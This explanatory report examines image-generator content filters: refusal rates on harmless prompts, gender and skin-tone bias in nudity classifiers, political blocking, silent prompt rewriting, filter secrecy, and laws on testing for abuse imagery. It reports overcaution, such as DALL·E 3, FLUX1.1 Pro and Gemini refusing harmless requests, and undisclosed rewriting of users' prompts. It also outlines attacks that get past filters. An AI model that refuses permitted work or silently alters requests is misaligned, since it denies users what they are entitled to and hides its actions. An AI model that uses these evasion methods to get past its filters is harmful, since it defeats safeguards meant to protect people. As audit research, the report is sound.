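| Copyright | 9.5 | 5.5 | 47.0 | 3.0 |
| Discrimination | 13.0 | 11.0 | 28.0 | 34.5 |
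| Self-harm | 18.0 | 9.0 | 10.0 | 35.0 |
| Sexual content | 68.0 | 34.0 | 36.5 | 62.0 |
| Illegal activities | 48.0 | 42.5 | 74.0 | 72.5 |
| Unethical or unsafe actions | 19.5 | 20.0 | 57.0 | 12.5 |
| Violence | 32.5 | 15.0 | 34.0 | 86.5 |
| Average | 29.1 | 18.5 | 51.7 | 35.9 |

The refusals behind the lowest rates may not be mistakes. DALL·E 3 refused only 7.5% of the copyright prompts through the API, and if up to 8% of those prompts were really harmful, all of those refusals could have been correct. Mislabelling cannot explain a rate of 88%, though. Since the API rate was so much lower for the same kind of prompt, the difference must come from the safeguards around the model. Cheng and colleagues suspect that OpenAI applied a stricter policy to the general public.

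The researchers also had Gemini write harmful counterparts to the test prompts. They counted a response as safe if the system refused or if at least two of three AI judges found the picture harmless. Systems that refused harmless prompts more often also tended to respond safely to harmful ones more often. The Spearman correlation between the two rates was 0.898, where 1 would mean that both rank the systems identically.

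Some of this correlation is built into the measure, because every refusal counts as a safe response. A filter that rejected half of all prompts at random would raise both figures. The correlation is also weaker between whole systems, at 0.7 when all five are ranked by their overall averages. Stable Diffusion 3.5, the fifth system in the test, refused 2.0% of the harmless prompts and responded safely to only 19.5% of the harmful ones. DALL·E 3's API refused fewer harmless prompts than Imagen 3 or FLUX1.1 Pro and also responded safely to more harmful ones (67.4%, compared with 57.5% and 62.2%), so Imagen 3 and FLUX1.1 Pro could probably have improved on both measures.

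FLUX1.1 Pro even refused harmless prompts about illegal activities more often than their harmful counterparts (72.5% against 58.4%). With about 200 prompts in each set, chance would rarely produce such a large gap.

*Exploring the Boundaries of Content Moderation in Text-to-Image Generation* (2024), another audit, found similarly large differences between services. The five generators it tested blocked about 24% of 805 attempts with prompts on social topics. Midjourney blocked the fewest, and DALL·E 3 in Microsoft's Image Creator blocked the most.

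### Blocking some people more than others

A filter's average error rate can hide the fact that most of the pictures it wrongly blocks show one group. *Auditing Image-based NSFW Classifiers for Content Filtering* (Leu, Nakashima and Garcia, 2024) tested three image filters on two public collections of photographs that contained nothing explicit, so every flag was a false positive. The researchers sorted the photographs by the perceived gender, skin tone and age of the people in them, and left out any that showed people from more than one group. The table shows the percentage of photographs wrongly flagged, by perceived gender.

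| Filter | Women, web photos | Men, web photos | Women, everyday scenes | Men, everyday scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION's classifier | 18.53 | 0.66 | 5.12 | 0.80 |
| NSFW-CNN | 1.25 | 0.21 | 0.83 | 0.24 |
| Stable Diffusion's 2022 filter | 5.55 | 4.11 | 1.25 | 1.24 |

In the web photos, LAION's classifier wrongly flagged women 28 times as often as men. Stable Diffusion's filter showed a much smaller gap between women and men in those photos, and almost none in the everyday scenes.

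These gaps alone do not prove that the filters react to gender, because web photos of women may include more swimwear or close-ups, and the researchers did not match clothing or pose. They also examined which parts of a picture influenced the decision, and found that LAION's classifier focused on women's faces. In one example it focused on a woman's face even though the man beside her was much more exposed. These findings make it more likely that the classifier responds directly to feminine faces, but they come from selected examples.

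An earlier analysis, *Uncurated Image-Text Datasets* (2023), found a larger gap for Stable Diffusion's filter. Women made up 35.04% of the sample but 51.61% of what the filter flagged, about twice the rate for everyone else. In the table, the rate for women in web photos is only 1.35 times the rate for men. Both studies used the same annotated collection, but Leu and colleagues included only photographs in which everyone had the same perceived gender, which may explain the difference.

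Stable Diffusion's filter also flagged 5.2% of web photos of people with lighter skin, compared with 1.6% for darker skin, and 9.1% of web photos showing children. Many of the flagged photos of children showed babies without clothes or in nappies. The filter also wrongly flagged sausages, bananas and doughnuts, and Leu and colleagues guessed that some of its 17 concepts stood for things with similar shapes. The concepts that Rando and colleagues had recovered include parts of the body, which fits that guess. They explain less well why the filter blocked pictures of Donald Trump.

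Filters can make similar mistakes with art. *An Art-centric perspective on AI-based content moderation of nudity* (2024) found that two of three algorithms wrongly flagged significantly more artworks depicting women than artworks depicting men.

There is less evidence about whether filters treat prompts unequally. *Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models* (2026), a survey, uses "censorship bias" to describe filters that suppress certain identities, and gives the example of a refused request for a photo of a person with bipolar disorder. To show bias, a tester would also have to request a photo of, say, a person with diabetes, and repeat both requests many times.

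In *IMPLICIT-Bench*, a study of stereotypes, Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026) sent 1,831 prompts three times each to Google's Nano Banana 2 and OpenAI's GPT-Image-2. Google's model returned no image for 21.2% of requests, compared with 0.3% for OpenAI's. The rate for Google's model was 44.0% for requests about race and 29.9% for those about religion.

Some of the refused prompts were strange, such as one about the "social and cultural outlook" of Persian people, but GPT-Image-2 drew nearly all of them. Race as a subject often led Nano Banana 2 to refuse, but the results do not show whether it refused prompts about one race more than another, because the prompts did not describe the same scene with different groups.

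Refusals can also make a generator look less biased. On a scale from 0 to 5 for how strongly an image reflected a stereotype, Google's Nano Banana 2 averaged 3.16 and GPT-Image-2 averaged 3.49. But Nano Banana 2's average leaves out the fifth of requests it refused, most of which were about race, religion and professions.

### Political blocking

In late August 2022, the Chinese company Baidu released a demo of an image generator called ERNIE-ViLG. MIT Technology Review tested it for *There's no Tiananmen Square in the new Chinese image-making AI* and found that it rejected the names of Xi Jinping, Mao Zedong and Baidu's founder, Robin Li, as well as the word "revolution" and a slang term for getting around China's internet controls. It allowed "government" but rejected "British government", so the filter must have checked combinations of words, unless "British" was itself on a blocklist.

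At first the error message said that the system had found sensitive words, so users knew what kind of filter they had encountered. By September 12, a new message said only that the content did not meet "relevant rules". Baidu had published no moderation policy for the model and declined to comment.

Chinese internet companies usually compile lists of sensitive words from government instructions and their own decisions, so an outsider can show that a word is blocked without knowing who wanted it blocked. Baidu probably added its founder's name on its own initiative, but the other words could have come from either source. Giada Pistilli, an ethicist at Hugging Face, said that Baidu could help by explaining whether it was following the law or its own judgement.

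Midjourney, an American company, also blocked Xi Jinping. The Decoder reported that Midjourney's generator would draw Angela Merkel and Joe Biden but not Xi, so the block cannot have come from a general rule against politicians. According to a March 2023 Washington Post report, Midjourney's founder, David Holz, had told users in 2022 that people in China being able to use the technology mattered more than the ability to make satire. Midjourney therefore blocked Xi deliberately, to keep access to China rather than to prevent harm from the pictures.

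These cases came to light because someone typed in a famous name. Urman, Lichtenegger and colleagues compared countries more systematically in *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems* (2026). They wrote 280 prompts about everyday subjects, 20 of them political, and adapted each to 31 combinations of language and place. For example, they gave the generators "A lawyer in Finland" in Finnish.

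In January 2025, DALL·E 3 refused 72% of the political requests about China, 66% of those about Taiwan, 52% of those about Ukraine written in Ukrainian, and 50% of those about Russia. For the English-speaking countries (the United States, Britain, Australia and India), the rate was below 17%. The researchers sought five images for each prompt and allowed up to five attempts per image, so occasional random refusals are unlikely to explain these results.

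Two of the four places with the highest refusal rates, Taiwan and Ukraine, are democracies. A rule that protected authoritarian governments from criticism would not explain those refusals, but a filter that reacted to places associated with conflict might. Language could also have affected the rates, because the researchers changed it together with the place. Sending the prompts about China in English and those about Australia in Chinese would have separated the two effects.

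The newer systems did not show the same pattern. In April 2026, OpenAI's GPT-Image-1.5 refused at most 20% of the prompts in any category, with no major differences between places. Google's Imagen 4 produced images for all 8,960 prompts. Its predecessor had refused 29.1% of the harmless prompts in OVERT, but Cheng and colleagues chose those prompts to provoke refusals.

### Telling a rule from a gap in the training data

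A generator may fail to draw a political event because a rule forbids it or because the training data contained no pictures of it. An error message suggests a rule, while a vague or wrong picture suggests missing training data. Neither sign is conclusive, because a system can silently replace a forbidden subject, and a model can learn to refuse without anyone writing a rule.

Matched prompts help because they change one thing at a time. Suppose a tester asks for a neutral portrait and a satirical cartoon of each of three leaders: the Chinese president, an equally famous foreign leader and an invented one. If the system draws all three portraits but refuses only the cartoon of the Chinese president, missing training data is a poor explanation, because the system can draw both the president's face and satirical cartoons of the other leaders.

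Researchers have developed this method further for text models. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) compares four Chinese and four American models on 58 pairs of harmful requests, one political and one not, matched for severity. The comparison subtracts any general tendency to refuse:

difference = (Chinese political − Chinese non-political) − (American political − American non-political)

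As a hypothetical example, if the Chinese models refused 60% of political and 20% of non-political requests, and the American models refused 25% and 15%, the gaps would be 40 and 10 percentage points, and the result would be the difference between them, 30 points. With eight models there are 70 ways to label four of them Chinese, so even the most extreme result would have a probability of 1 in 70, or 1.4%, if the labels made no difference. Requests about foreign and fictional places got equivalent results, so naming a place was not enough to cause the effect found for China.

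*Political Censorship in Large Language Models Originating from China* used 145 political questions and found that Chinese models refused more often than others. The gap was smaller for less sensitive questions, so a general difference in model quality cannot fully explain it. The study does not claim to show that regulation caused the refusals.

Training data can also carry censorship into a model. Amed and Knockel (2025), in *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLM*, warn that a model trained on state-censored text is more likely to agree with the state in its output. Such a model could selectively avoid a subject, as if following a rule, even if its developers never intended this. American models may have a related problem. According to Fortune (2026), Meta's Oversight Board tested models from four American companies, including OpenAI and Google, and found that the models refused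 requests to criticise a government more than twice as often when that government restricted political speech.

Matched prompts can therefore rule out the possibility that a model never learned a subject, but they cannot always distinguish a written rule from a tendency learned in training. With an open image model, a researcher could switch off the filter and see whether the model draws the subject. Researchers studying a hosted service have only indirect evidence, such as Baidu's first error message.

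### Changing the prompt instead of refusing it

A company can reduce refusals by rewriting prompts, but the user may then get a picture of something else. Cheng and colleagues had Gemini reword harmless prompts to make refusals less likely. For those related to illegal activities, DALL·E 3's refusal rate in ChatGPT fell from 74.0% to 3.0%, but only 44.0% of the new prompts kept the original meaning.

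The best-known disputes about prompt rewriting concern the people depicted. On July 18, 2022, OpenAI announced that DALL·E 2 would generate a more diverse range of people when a prompt such as "firefighter" did not specify race or gender. The company wanted its images to reflect the world's population more accurately. It reported that users were 12 times more likely to say the results included people of diverse backgrounds, but it did not explain how the technique worked.

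Within days, users found strong evidence that OpenAI was adding words to their prompts. They asked for a person holding a sign and ended the prompt before giving the sign's wording. Some signs said "black" or "female", which the users had not typed. Most likely, OpenAI had added such words to the end of the prompt and DALL·E 2 treated them as the text for the sign. Critics objected that the additions left the model's biases in place and changed people's requests without telling them.

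OpenAI was trying to solve a real problem. Dai and colleagues found that when the prompt did not specify the relevant attribute, the open model Qwen-Image drew the stereotype in 52% of images and the opposite in 5%. They had selected prompts on which this model leaned towards the stereotype, so the figures exaggerate how common the problem is. Where the tendency was strongest, 31% of images still showed the stereotype even when the prompt asked for the opposite.

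Automatically adding words to a prompt is a crude remedy for stereotyping, because the system has to identify which stereotype the prompt evokes. Dai and colleagues tested prompt rewriting and a method that alters the prompt's embedding. The best versions improved a combined score for bias and accuracy by up to 9.5 points when the researchers supplied the stereotype, but by no more than 2.9 when the program had to look it up.

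The system also has to avoid adding variety where it would be wrong. In February 2024, users of Google's Gemini posted pictures it had generated of German soldiers from 1943 and American founding fathers as people of colour. Castleman and Korolova (2025), in *Adultification Bias in LLMs and Text-to-Image Models*, call this kind of error a "factuality tax", where efforts to increase diversity produce demographically impossible images. Users also complained of unequal refusals, and Cheng and colleagues cite a report that Gemini rejected requests for pictures of white people but accepted similar requests for other groups.

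Google suspended Gemini's images of people on February 22. The next day Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior vice president, said Google had tuned Gemini to show a range of people but had failed to account for prompts where a range was clearly wrong. He said the model had also become much more cautious than intended and refused some harmless prompts. Critics on the right saw political bias against white people, while others thought Google had pursued a reasonable aim without regard to context. Raghavan did not say whether the tuning added words to prompts or changed the model itself, and outsiders could not tell from the pictures alone.

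### Why a rewrite is harder to notice

A user whose prompt is refused knows immediately and can try the same request with one word changed. A silently rewritten prompt produces a normal-looking picture, and because every generator fills in details the prompt leaves open, the user can't tell from a single image whether a detail came from the model or from added words.

Suppose a generator draws a woman for 20% of requests for a doctor, and hidden rewriting raises this to 50%. If a tester knew the original rate, five or more women in ten images would be fairly good evidence of rewriting, since an unaltered system would produce that result only about 3% of the time. Even then, the tester would miss the rewriting 38% of the time. In practice the tester doesn't know the original rate, because the company offers only the version with rewriting. Gemini's errors were easy to spot because people already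 knew what the founding fathers looked like.

Access to the rewritten text removes most of this difficulty. It let researchers measure how DALL·E 3 softens violent prompts, and it let Urman and colleagues see what three systems added to their prompts. DALL·E 3 turned "a family" into a picnic with an East Asian mother, a white father, and Black, South Asian and Middle Eastern children. When the prompt named a country, the systems often added stereotypes instead of diversity, such as the Sydney Opera House and a koala for an opposition politician in Australia.

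For Swiss and Nordic settings, 77% to 96% of the rewritten prompts contained at least one of the ten most distinctive added words, such as "snow" or "chalet", whatever their subject. To test whether the rewriting affected the pictures, the researchers gave the original and rewritten prompts to two open models that don't rewrite prompts. Kangaroos became typical of the Australian images only with the rewritten prompts. India was a partial exception, because the open models included bindis and dhotis in the images even with the original prompts.

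This experiment is good evidence that rewriting can cause stereotyped pictures, but it covered mainly English-speaking countries and used only one rewriting model, GPT-5.4-nano. The researchers chose that model partly for its low price, and ChatGPT may use a different one.

Whether users can see the rewritten prompt depends on the company and on how they reach the system. OpenAI and Google returned rewritten prompts to Urman and colleagues through their programming interfaces, but their ordinary websites do not show them, and users typically cannot turn the rewriting off. With GPT-Image-1.5, programmers can choose which language model does the rewriting. xAI also rewrites prompts, but around March 2026 its interface began returning an empty field instead of the rewritten prompt, so the researchers had to leave xAI out. OpenAI returned no rewritten prompt when DALL·E 3 refused a request, so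 outsiders could not check whether the rewriting had caused the refusal.

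## Whether undisclosed filters can be trusted, and who may test them

A user whose harmless request fails usually has to take the company's word for the reason. Companies have some good reasons to keep details of their filters private, but the need to hide a list of offensive words doesn't justify hiding the rule behind it. It therefore helps to ask separately about the policy, the mechanisms that enforce it and their settings. Outsiders who test filters for images of child sexual abuse face an additional obstacle, because a test that gets past the filter may be a crime.

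### The case for disclosure

Rando and colleagues argued in 2022 that developers should document their safety measures openly. They said that hiding the concepts in Stable Diffusion's filter had not protected those concepts and had kept other developers from seeing what the filter missed. They also said that the same method could conceal censorship.

Hiding the concepts clearly failed. The researchers recovered most of them with little effort, and could get explicit pictures past the filter without them. But Stable Diffusion's developers had given every user the embeddings, which made guesses easy to check. A company that runs a generator on its own servers doesn't have to release them. Villa and colleagues found good evidence that DALL·E 2 had a blocklist, but they could test only one guess at a time. The Stable Diffusion case shows that hiding a short list inside a public download is futile,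 but not that every secret filter will leak.

The claim about other developers is the strongest. Someone who built a children's drawing app on Stable Diffusion might reasonably have assumed that its "safety checker" blocked gore. Rando and colleagues concluded that the filter was probably unsuitable for applications with high safety standards, and that poor documentation had kept developers from adding stronger protection. One sentence saying that the filter detected only sexual content would have solved most of this problem without revealing any of the specific concepts it checked for.

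A research paper had already described the gap, but in June 2026 Bouchaud and Semenzin found that the few Hugging Face Spaces with an output check typically still used the same filter. Some developers may have wanted only a nudity filter, but others may never have seen the paper.

Censorship is a realistic worry because a list of embeddings can hide any concept. If the developers had added an eighteenth concept for a politician's name, a reader of the code would have seen only one more row of 768 numbers. Rando and colleagues also pointed to concerns about secrecy at OpenAI, citing a Twitter post by Emad Mostaque, then the head of Stability AI, which had itself just released a model with a hidden list. Midjourney blocked Xi Jinping's name, a rule that nobody could have deduced from a general policy against harmful images and that a tester could discover only by thinking to try that name.

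### Kerckhoffs's principle

Rando and colleagues support openness by citing a principle Auguste Kerckhoffs published in 1883, that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. They restate this as the principle that security should not rely on the secrecy of a system's components. Their version omits the exception for the key, which matters a great deal here.

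Cryptographers can publish their designs because keys are random and there are too many to try. A 128-bit key has 2¹²⁸ possible values, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸. At a billion guesses a second, trying them all would take about 10²² years. The concepts in a filter are not random, so a list of them makes a very poor key. If a developer chooses a two-word phrase from the 10,000 most common English words, there are 10,000² = 100 million possibilities, and the same machine could try them all in a tenth of a second.

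A classifier also makes mistakes even when nobody attacks it. Someone who has its weights can calculate which small change to an image would lower its score fastest, while knowing the design of a good cipher gives no comparable help. If a key leaks, its owner can replace it in seconds, but a company with a compromised classifier has to train a new one, which will also make mistakes.

Keeping the classifier on a company's servers also makes attacks slower and easier to notice. Suppose one in 500 versions of a prohibited request gets past a filter. A person with a private copy would need about 500 tries, and nobody else would see them. If a service suspends an account after ten blocked requests, the same search would use up about 50 accounts and leave a record of each attempt.

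Such obstacles slow attackers but do not stop them. RISE and the simple image changes that Alecci and colleagues tested both succeeded against commercial services without inside knowledge.

A strict filter can also resist attack when its settings are known. On the local test system where Kharlapenko and colleagues set the threshold themselves, an automated search method called Curiosity produced prohibited images in 13.0% of attempts at a lenient threshold of 0.85 and in none at a strict 0.05. The threshold level, not secrecy, made the difference. However, the search program did not have the classifier's weights, so the experiment did not test full disclosure.

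Kerckhoffs's principle therefore applies to filters as a warning. A company should assume that outsiders will learn its policy and the general design of its filters, and should make sure the filters still work after that happens. The principle does not require the company to publish a classifier's weights, because a classifier has no separate key that would keep it secure after publication.

### What secrecy can protect

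Stable Diffusion's developers told Rando and colleagues that they had hidden the concepts to limit users' exposure to explicit content. The documentation that natolambert drafted gave another reason, to make reverse-engineering less likely. Rando and colleagues accepted the first reason as valid but thought the disadvantages were greater. Sparing users is a reasonable aim, but it justifies hiding only the wording of the list. Developers can still describe the list in general terms or put the full version behind a warning.

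A better reason for secrecy is that it slows down people who adapt to a filter, though this mainly justifies hiding the filter's settings. Users can learn exactly which words to avoid from a published blocklist, but much less from knowing only that one exists. Exact scores for each picture can be as useful as a word list, because they give an automated search a second guide besides its judge. Google Cloud lets customers request rounded safety scores, which is a sensible compromise because customers can see roughly why a filter blocked a picture, but small improvements in an attack may not show up.

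There is also a case for withholding successful attacks, though it applies more to researchers' findings than to companies' filters. Kharlapenko and colleagues are withholding their successful prompts and the judge's criteria for hate and suicide, which they consider easier to misuse than its other criteria. They also say they coordinated with the affected companies before publication.

A published attack does more harm when nobody can repair the target. Kharlapenko and colleagues observe that companies often block prompts that have already worked, so an attack on a hosted service may stop working within weeks. The developers of an open-weight model cannot change copies that people have already downloaded, so an attack on those copies can remain useful for years.

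### What companies should publish

None of these reasons justifies hiding a policy. Users need to know what a service forbids, including any political subjects. Stating a rule clearly doesn't require publishing a list of offensive terms, and it gives attackers little help. A company that blocks pictures of a head of state to keep access to a market can say so, and embarrassment about the policy is not a safety reason to hide it.

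A company can also outline its mechanisms, as OpenAI does in its September 2026 card for ChatGPT Images 2.5 and Google Cloud does in its documentation. Both companies tell programmers how to check whether a filter blocked the prompt or the image.

These disclosures are much better than a bare refusal, but they leave important questions open. Readers cannot tell from OpenAI's card whether Images 2.5 uses a blocklist, much less whether it contains politicians' names.

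Secrecy is easiest to justify for the exact word lists, thresholds and classifier weights of hosted services. Even there, companies should disclose the political entries on their word lists, since hiding them protects the company from criticism and does little to protect anyone else. Determined users can extract most settings from an open-weight model anyway, so its developers lose little by documenting them, and other developers gain a lot.

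### Earning trust without full publication

Published error rates are useful if they cover both kinds of mistake, as OpenAI's 2025 results for the GPT-4o image generator did.

Outsiders also need enough information to check the figures. OpenAI reported that 1.09% of its hostile test prompts for Images 2.5 would have given the user an unsafe image. If an auditor sent 1,000 comparable prompts and got 11 unsafe images, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.6% to 2%. A test of that size could detect an error of a factor of three in OpenAI's figure, but not an error of a third. The auditor would also need to know what kind of prompts OpenAI used and how it defined an unsafe image.

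A company could let a vetted auditor inspect settings it does not want to publish. For example, an outside institute could examine the company's blocklist and report whether it contained political names and how many harmless requests it blocked. This would answer the censorship question far more reliably than guessing names one at a time. But the public would have to trust the auditor, who might depend on the company for payment or future access. The company could also change the list after an inspection, so the auditor would need to inspect it more than once.

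Independent groups can address that weakness by testing repeatedly, without the company's cooperation. They can publish the method and a sample of prompts but keep the rest for later rounds, so that the company can't simply block the test prompts.

Rando and colleagues proposed adapting the procedures that security researchers already use to report software faults. Each developer would have a formal security policy and a contact for reports, and a public register would list known failures of safety filters. A contact address is useful only if someone reads the messages. When Mindgard sent OpenAI a report in May 2026, it received an automated reply.

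Researchers who find a fault usually tell the company privately and publish after it has had time to fix it. *Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI* (Mai, Heine and colleagues, 2026) explains why this works badly for sexual abuse imagery. Generative AI has no central body to coordinate such reports, as the CERT Coordination Center does for software. The procedure also assumes that the recipient wants to fix the problem, but a website that makes money by undressing people in photographs would treat a report as advice on avoiding detection.

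### When a test may be a crime

Mai and colleagues, most of whom work at Britain's AI Security Institute, compare the law in England and Wales with US law on child sexual abuse material (CSAM) and on intimate imagery of real adults who have not consented to it.

In England and Wales, creating a photorealistic sexual image of a child is an offence even if the child does not exist. In the United States, the Supreme Court held in 2002 that purely synthetic images are protected speech unless they are obscene or depict an identifiable child, and Congress clarified in 2003 that obscene synthetic images are prohibited. Whether an image is obscene depends partly on the standards of the local community and on whether the work has serious artistic or scientific value.

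WebWire's press release *New method aims to keep kids safe from illegal AI-generated content* states that generating CSAM is illegal in the US whatever the purpose. That is too simple if it means every synthetic image of this kind, because legality can depend on whether the image resembles a real child or whether a court would call it obscene. But a tester can't know either of these before running a prompt. The US has no exemption for approved testers, so a researcher with good intentions takes the same risk as anyone else.

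Developers have a duty to keep their products from generating this material, but the obvious way to check is to try to generate it. According to a memorandum published by UK Parliament during the passage of new legislation, developers therefore could not tell when their safeguards failed or verify that an improvement had worked.

Some testing takes place, such as the tests Black Forest Labs commissioned for FLUX.2. Whether testing is legal depends on the country, the prompts and what the generator produces.

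Researchers often test filters on substitutes for child sexual abuse material (CSAM), such as adult nudity or harmless pictures of children. Mai and colleagues warn that the results may not carry over, because a model may represent CSAM differently. A filter that catches 95% of adult nudity could do better or worse on CSAM, and researchers couldn't tell which from that test.

A generator still needs testing after its training data is filtered, because it may combine what it learned about children from ordinary photographs with what it learned about nudity from photographs of adults.

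### An audit that generates no pictures

*Evaluation without Generation* (Suriyakumar, Sekhari and colleagues, April 2026) describes a way to check some models without producing an image. The researchers come from MIT, Boston University and Thorn, a child-safety charity.

The method examines LoRAs, small add-on files that adapt an image generator to a particular style or subject. People share them widely because they are easy to make and much smaller than a whole model. Most are harmless, but offenders have made some specifically to generate child abuse imagery, including images of particular victims. A site that receives thousands of uploads cannot check each one by generating images with it, and it cannot legally use that method to test for child abuse imagery.

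The procedure, called Gaussian probing, has five steps:

1. Combine the add-on with the generator it was made for.
2. Fill the generator's grid with random noise, without giving it a prompt.
3. Let the network remove noise, and record the activations (the numbers it computes internally) at several steps.
4. Average the activations over the steps, then repeat with many different grids of noise and average those results.
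5. Give the averages to a classifier that has learned from add-ons whose purpose is known.

For each activation, with T steps and m grids of noise, the calculation is:

summary = (1/m) × sum over grids of [(1/T) × sum over steps of the activation]

Suppose one activation has the values 0.2 and 0.4 over two steps with one grid, and 0.6 and 0.8 with another. The averages for the two grids are 0.3 and 0.7, so the summary is 0.5. A real summary contains many such numbers. An add-on trained on one kind of picture shifts them in a characteristic direction, even though the input is only noise, and the classifier learns to recognise that shift.

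Suriyakumar told WebWire that the team never ran a model to the end. That may matter legally as well as ethically. According to Mai and colleagues, official guidance in Britain and the US treats data that can be converted into an image as equivalent to the image. The finished grid of a diffusion model is arguably such data, even if nobody expands it into pixels.

### What the audit found

Suriyakumar and colleagues first trained 1,000 harmless and 1,000 pornographic add-ons for each of the generators Stable Diffusion 1.5, SDXL and FLUX.1-dev. All the pornography showed adults. They compared Gaussian probing with a simpler classifier that took the numbers in each file directly as input.

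On two of the three generators, the simpler classifier did better than Gaussian probing with add-ons trained on unfamiliar collections of pictures. But it could also tell apart two harmless collections, which suggests that it had learned to recognise particular datasets as well as pornography. Gaussian probing mostly could not tell harmless collections apart, as expected if it responds to the content, though SDXL was a partial exception.

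The researchers then used add-ons from the model-sharing site Civitai, 493 of them harmless and 525 pornographic. (The paper gives the total as 1,118, but these figures add up to 1,018.) They altered the files to remove a superficial clue without changing how the add-ons behaved. They measured the effect by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen pornographic add-on gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. The simpler classifier's AUROC fell from 0.920 to 0.832, while that of Gaussian probing rose from 0.924 to 0.943. This is good evidence that Gaussian probing resists one form of disguise, the only one the researchers tested.

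For the main test, organisations with legal authority to hold CSAM-specialised add-ons let the researchers use them without possessing them. Gaussian probing correctly identified all of these add-ons.

| Generator | CSAM add-ons tested | Identified | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 18 | 18 | 81% to 100% |
| SDXL | 34 | 34 | 90% to 100% |
| FLUX.1-dev | 74 | 74 | 95% to 100% |

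The 100% accuracy reported in the press release is actually recall, which does not count false alarms. For FLUX.1-dev, the method wrongly classed 4.21% of harmless add-ons as CSAM-specialised and gave the same label to 1.90% of adult pornography add-ons. For the other two generators, the rate for harmless add-ons was below 1%. Some of the flags on pornographic add-ons may have been correct, because the makers of those add-ons could have used abuse images in training.

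Even a false-alarm rate of 1% would create a lot of work for a large site. If 100 of 100,000 uploads were specialised for CSAM, the method might flag all 100, along with about 999 of the other 99,900. Only about 9% of the flagged files would then be specialised for CSAM. Moderators could not generate pictures to check the doubtful files, so they would have to rely on descriptions, sample images and the uploader's history, or send the files to an authorised organisation.

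Suriyakumar and colleagues are more cautious than the press release. They present the results as evidence that the method can separate the groups in their data, and do not claim near-perfect detection in practice. The method looks for add-ons trained directly on a prohibited category. It does not cover harmless files that become harmful when combined, and nobody has shown that it works on a complete model such as FLUX.1-dev. It requires access to a model's weights, so outsiders cannot use it to audit ChatGPT or Gemini.

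Others cannot easily repeat the main test either. To avoid helping offenders, the researchers withheld the names and sources of the CSAM add-ons and how they verified them. They published the method itself in detail, and asked anyone who finds a way around it to report it privately and wait to publish until the method's users have a fix. This division is defensible because other groups can examine the idea and try it on legal material. *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights* (2026) presents another detector that works from weights, so organisations with access to such add-ons could compare the two.

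### Authorised testers in Britain

The British government wants to let selected organisations test generators directly. In November 2025, Lord Hanson of Flint introduced government amendments in the House of Lords to create a legal defence for authorised testers (Hansard, *Crime and Policing Bill Debate*, 2025). The government's announcement, *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source*, names AI developers and charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation as possible testers. According to the BBC's *UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing*, they would be able to test models before release, though some campaigners thought the plan did not go far enough.

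The plan became section 111 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, which has been in force since June 29, 2026. The section only lets a minister create the defence through regulations. In November, Mai and colleagues described the defence as not yet operational, so a British researcher who generated CSAM in a test that month could not have relied on it.

Under section 111, the regulations can protect investigating whether someone made or adapted a technology to create prohibited material, and testing whether a technology can be used to create it. The second protection would cover testing an ordinary commercial generator with a weak filter. The minister can attach conditions to an authorisation, withdraw it and charge fees, and the regulations can make breaking those conditions an offence.

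The offences listed in section 112 include not only those involving child abuse imagery but also creating intimate images of adults, possessing extreme pornography and publishing obscene articles. Earlier wording in the bill would have allowed tests only to investigate child abuse image generators, according to the memorandum from UK Parliament.

The scheme would solve the tester's legal problem without making any filter public. But section 111 does not require companies to submit to tests or publish the results, and it gives nobody a right to become a tester. A university group or a newspaper would have to apply and might have to pay. Whether the public learns anything will depend on the conditions the minister sets.

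The Act also creates an offence of making, possessing or supplying a child abuse image generator, with a maximum sentence of five years. The offence covers things "made or adapted" for that use. The UK government's factsheet *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) says the offence targets offenders who optimise models for abuse and will not criminalise AI developers whose models other people misuse. In August 2026, the official text still listed the offence as not in force. Once it is in force, researchers who want to keep specialised add-ons for work like that of Suriyakumar and colleagues will need a defence. Section 112 already allows the testing regulations to cover the offence.

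Rules on intimate images of adults have changed faster. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 (Commencement No. 5) Regulations 2026* brought an offence of creating such images, or requesting their creation, into force on February 6, 2026. The offence covers images made without consent, so a tester can use a photograph of a willing colleague. Bouchaud and Semenzin instead avoided the problem by testing image-editing models on a picture of a person who did not exist.

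### Duties on companies and protection for researchers

Other laws put duties on the companies. Britain's Online Safety Act requires social networks and search services to take proportionate measures against illegal content. CSAM and non-consensual intimate images are in the category with the strictest duties. Ofcom, the regulator, opened an investigation into X under this law in January 2026 over the sexualised images made with Grok. The European Commission opened its own investigation the same month under the EU's Digital Services Act.

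Unlike the Reuters journalists who tested Grok from outside, the regulator Ofcom can demand information from a company, and the Online Safety Act contains criminal offences connected with such demands. Ofcom could therefore ask whether X had filtered its public Grok account but not the chatbot, a question raised by the tests that the journalists could not answer from their results. The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* also gives Ofcom's staff a defence to the new image-generator offence when they carry out online safety work.

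A law about social networks and search does not clearly cover a chatbot that creates a picture for one person. UKTN's *New law cracks down on misogynistic abuse online* (2026) reports that the Crime and Policing Act requires AI chatbots such as Grok to protect users from illegal content. UKTN published this in April, when much of the Act was not yet in force, so the report does not establish when the duty began.

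The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires disclosure to regulators and business customers instead of the public. If an image generator counts as a general-purpose model, its developer must keep technical documentation for the authorities and tell companies that build on the model enough to understand its capabilities and limitations. This second duty would have helped the developers who could not see the gaps in Stable Diffusion's filter. But the Act exempts most models with free and open-source licences from both duties, so some developers could still be unable to see such gaps. For models that pose a systemic risk, the Act also requires adversarial testing and reports of serious incidents, but it does not give independent researchers a general right to test.

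US law mostly concerns what happens to an image after someone has made it. The TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025 makes it a federal crime to distribute intimate images without consent, and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. It doesn't prohibit creating or possessing them, though some states do. Mai and colleagues also describe state laws on the tools themselves. Texas prohibits developing or distributing an AI system with the sole intent of producing CSAM. Minnesota's law is based on what a service does, and prohibits its owner from letting users undress an identifiable person in an image, unless doing so requires substantial technical or artistic skill from the user.

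The Minnesota rule makes the quality of a filter more important because it is based on a product's function rather than the company's intent. A company can still say that it never wanted users to make such pictures, but that defense is much weaker under this kind of law. An outside test showing that a plain request produces such a picture could become evidence against the company.

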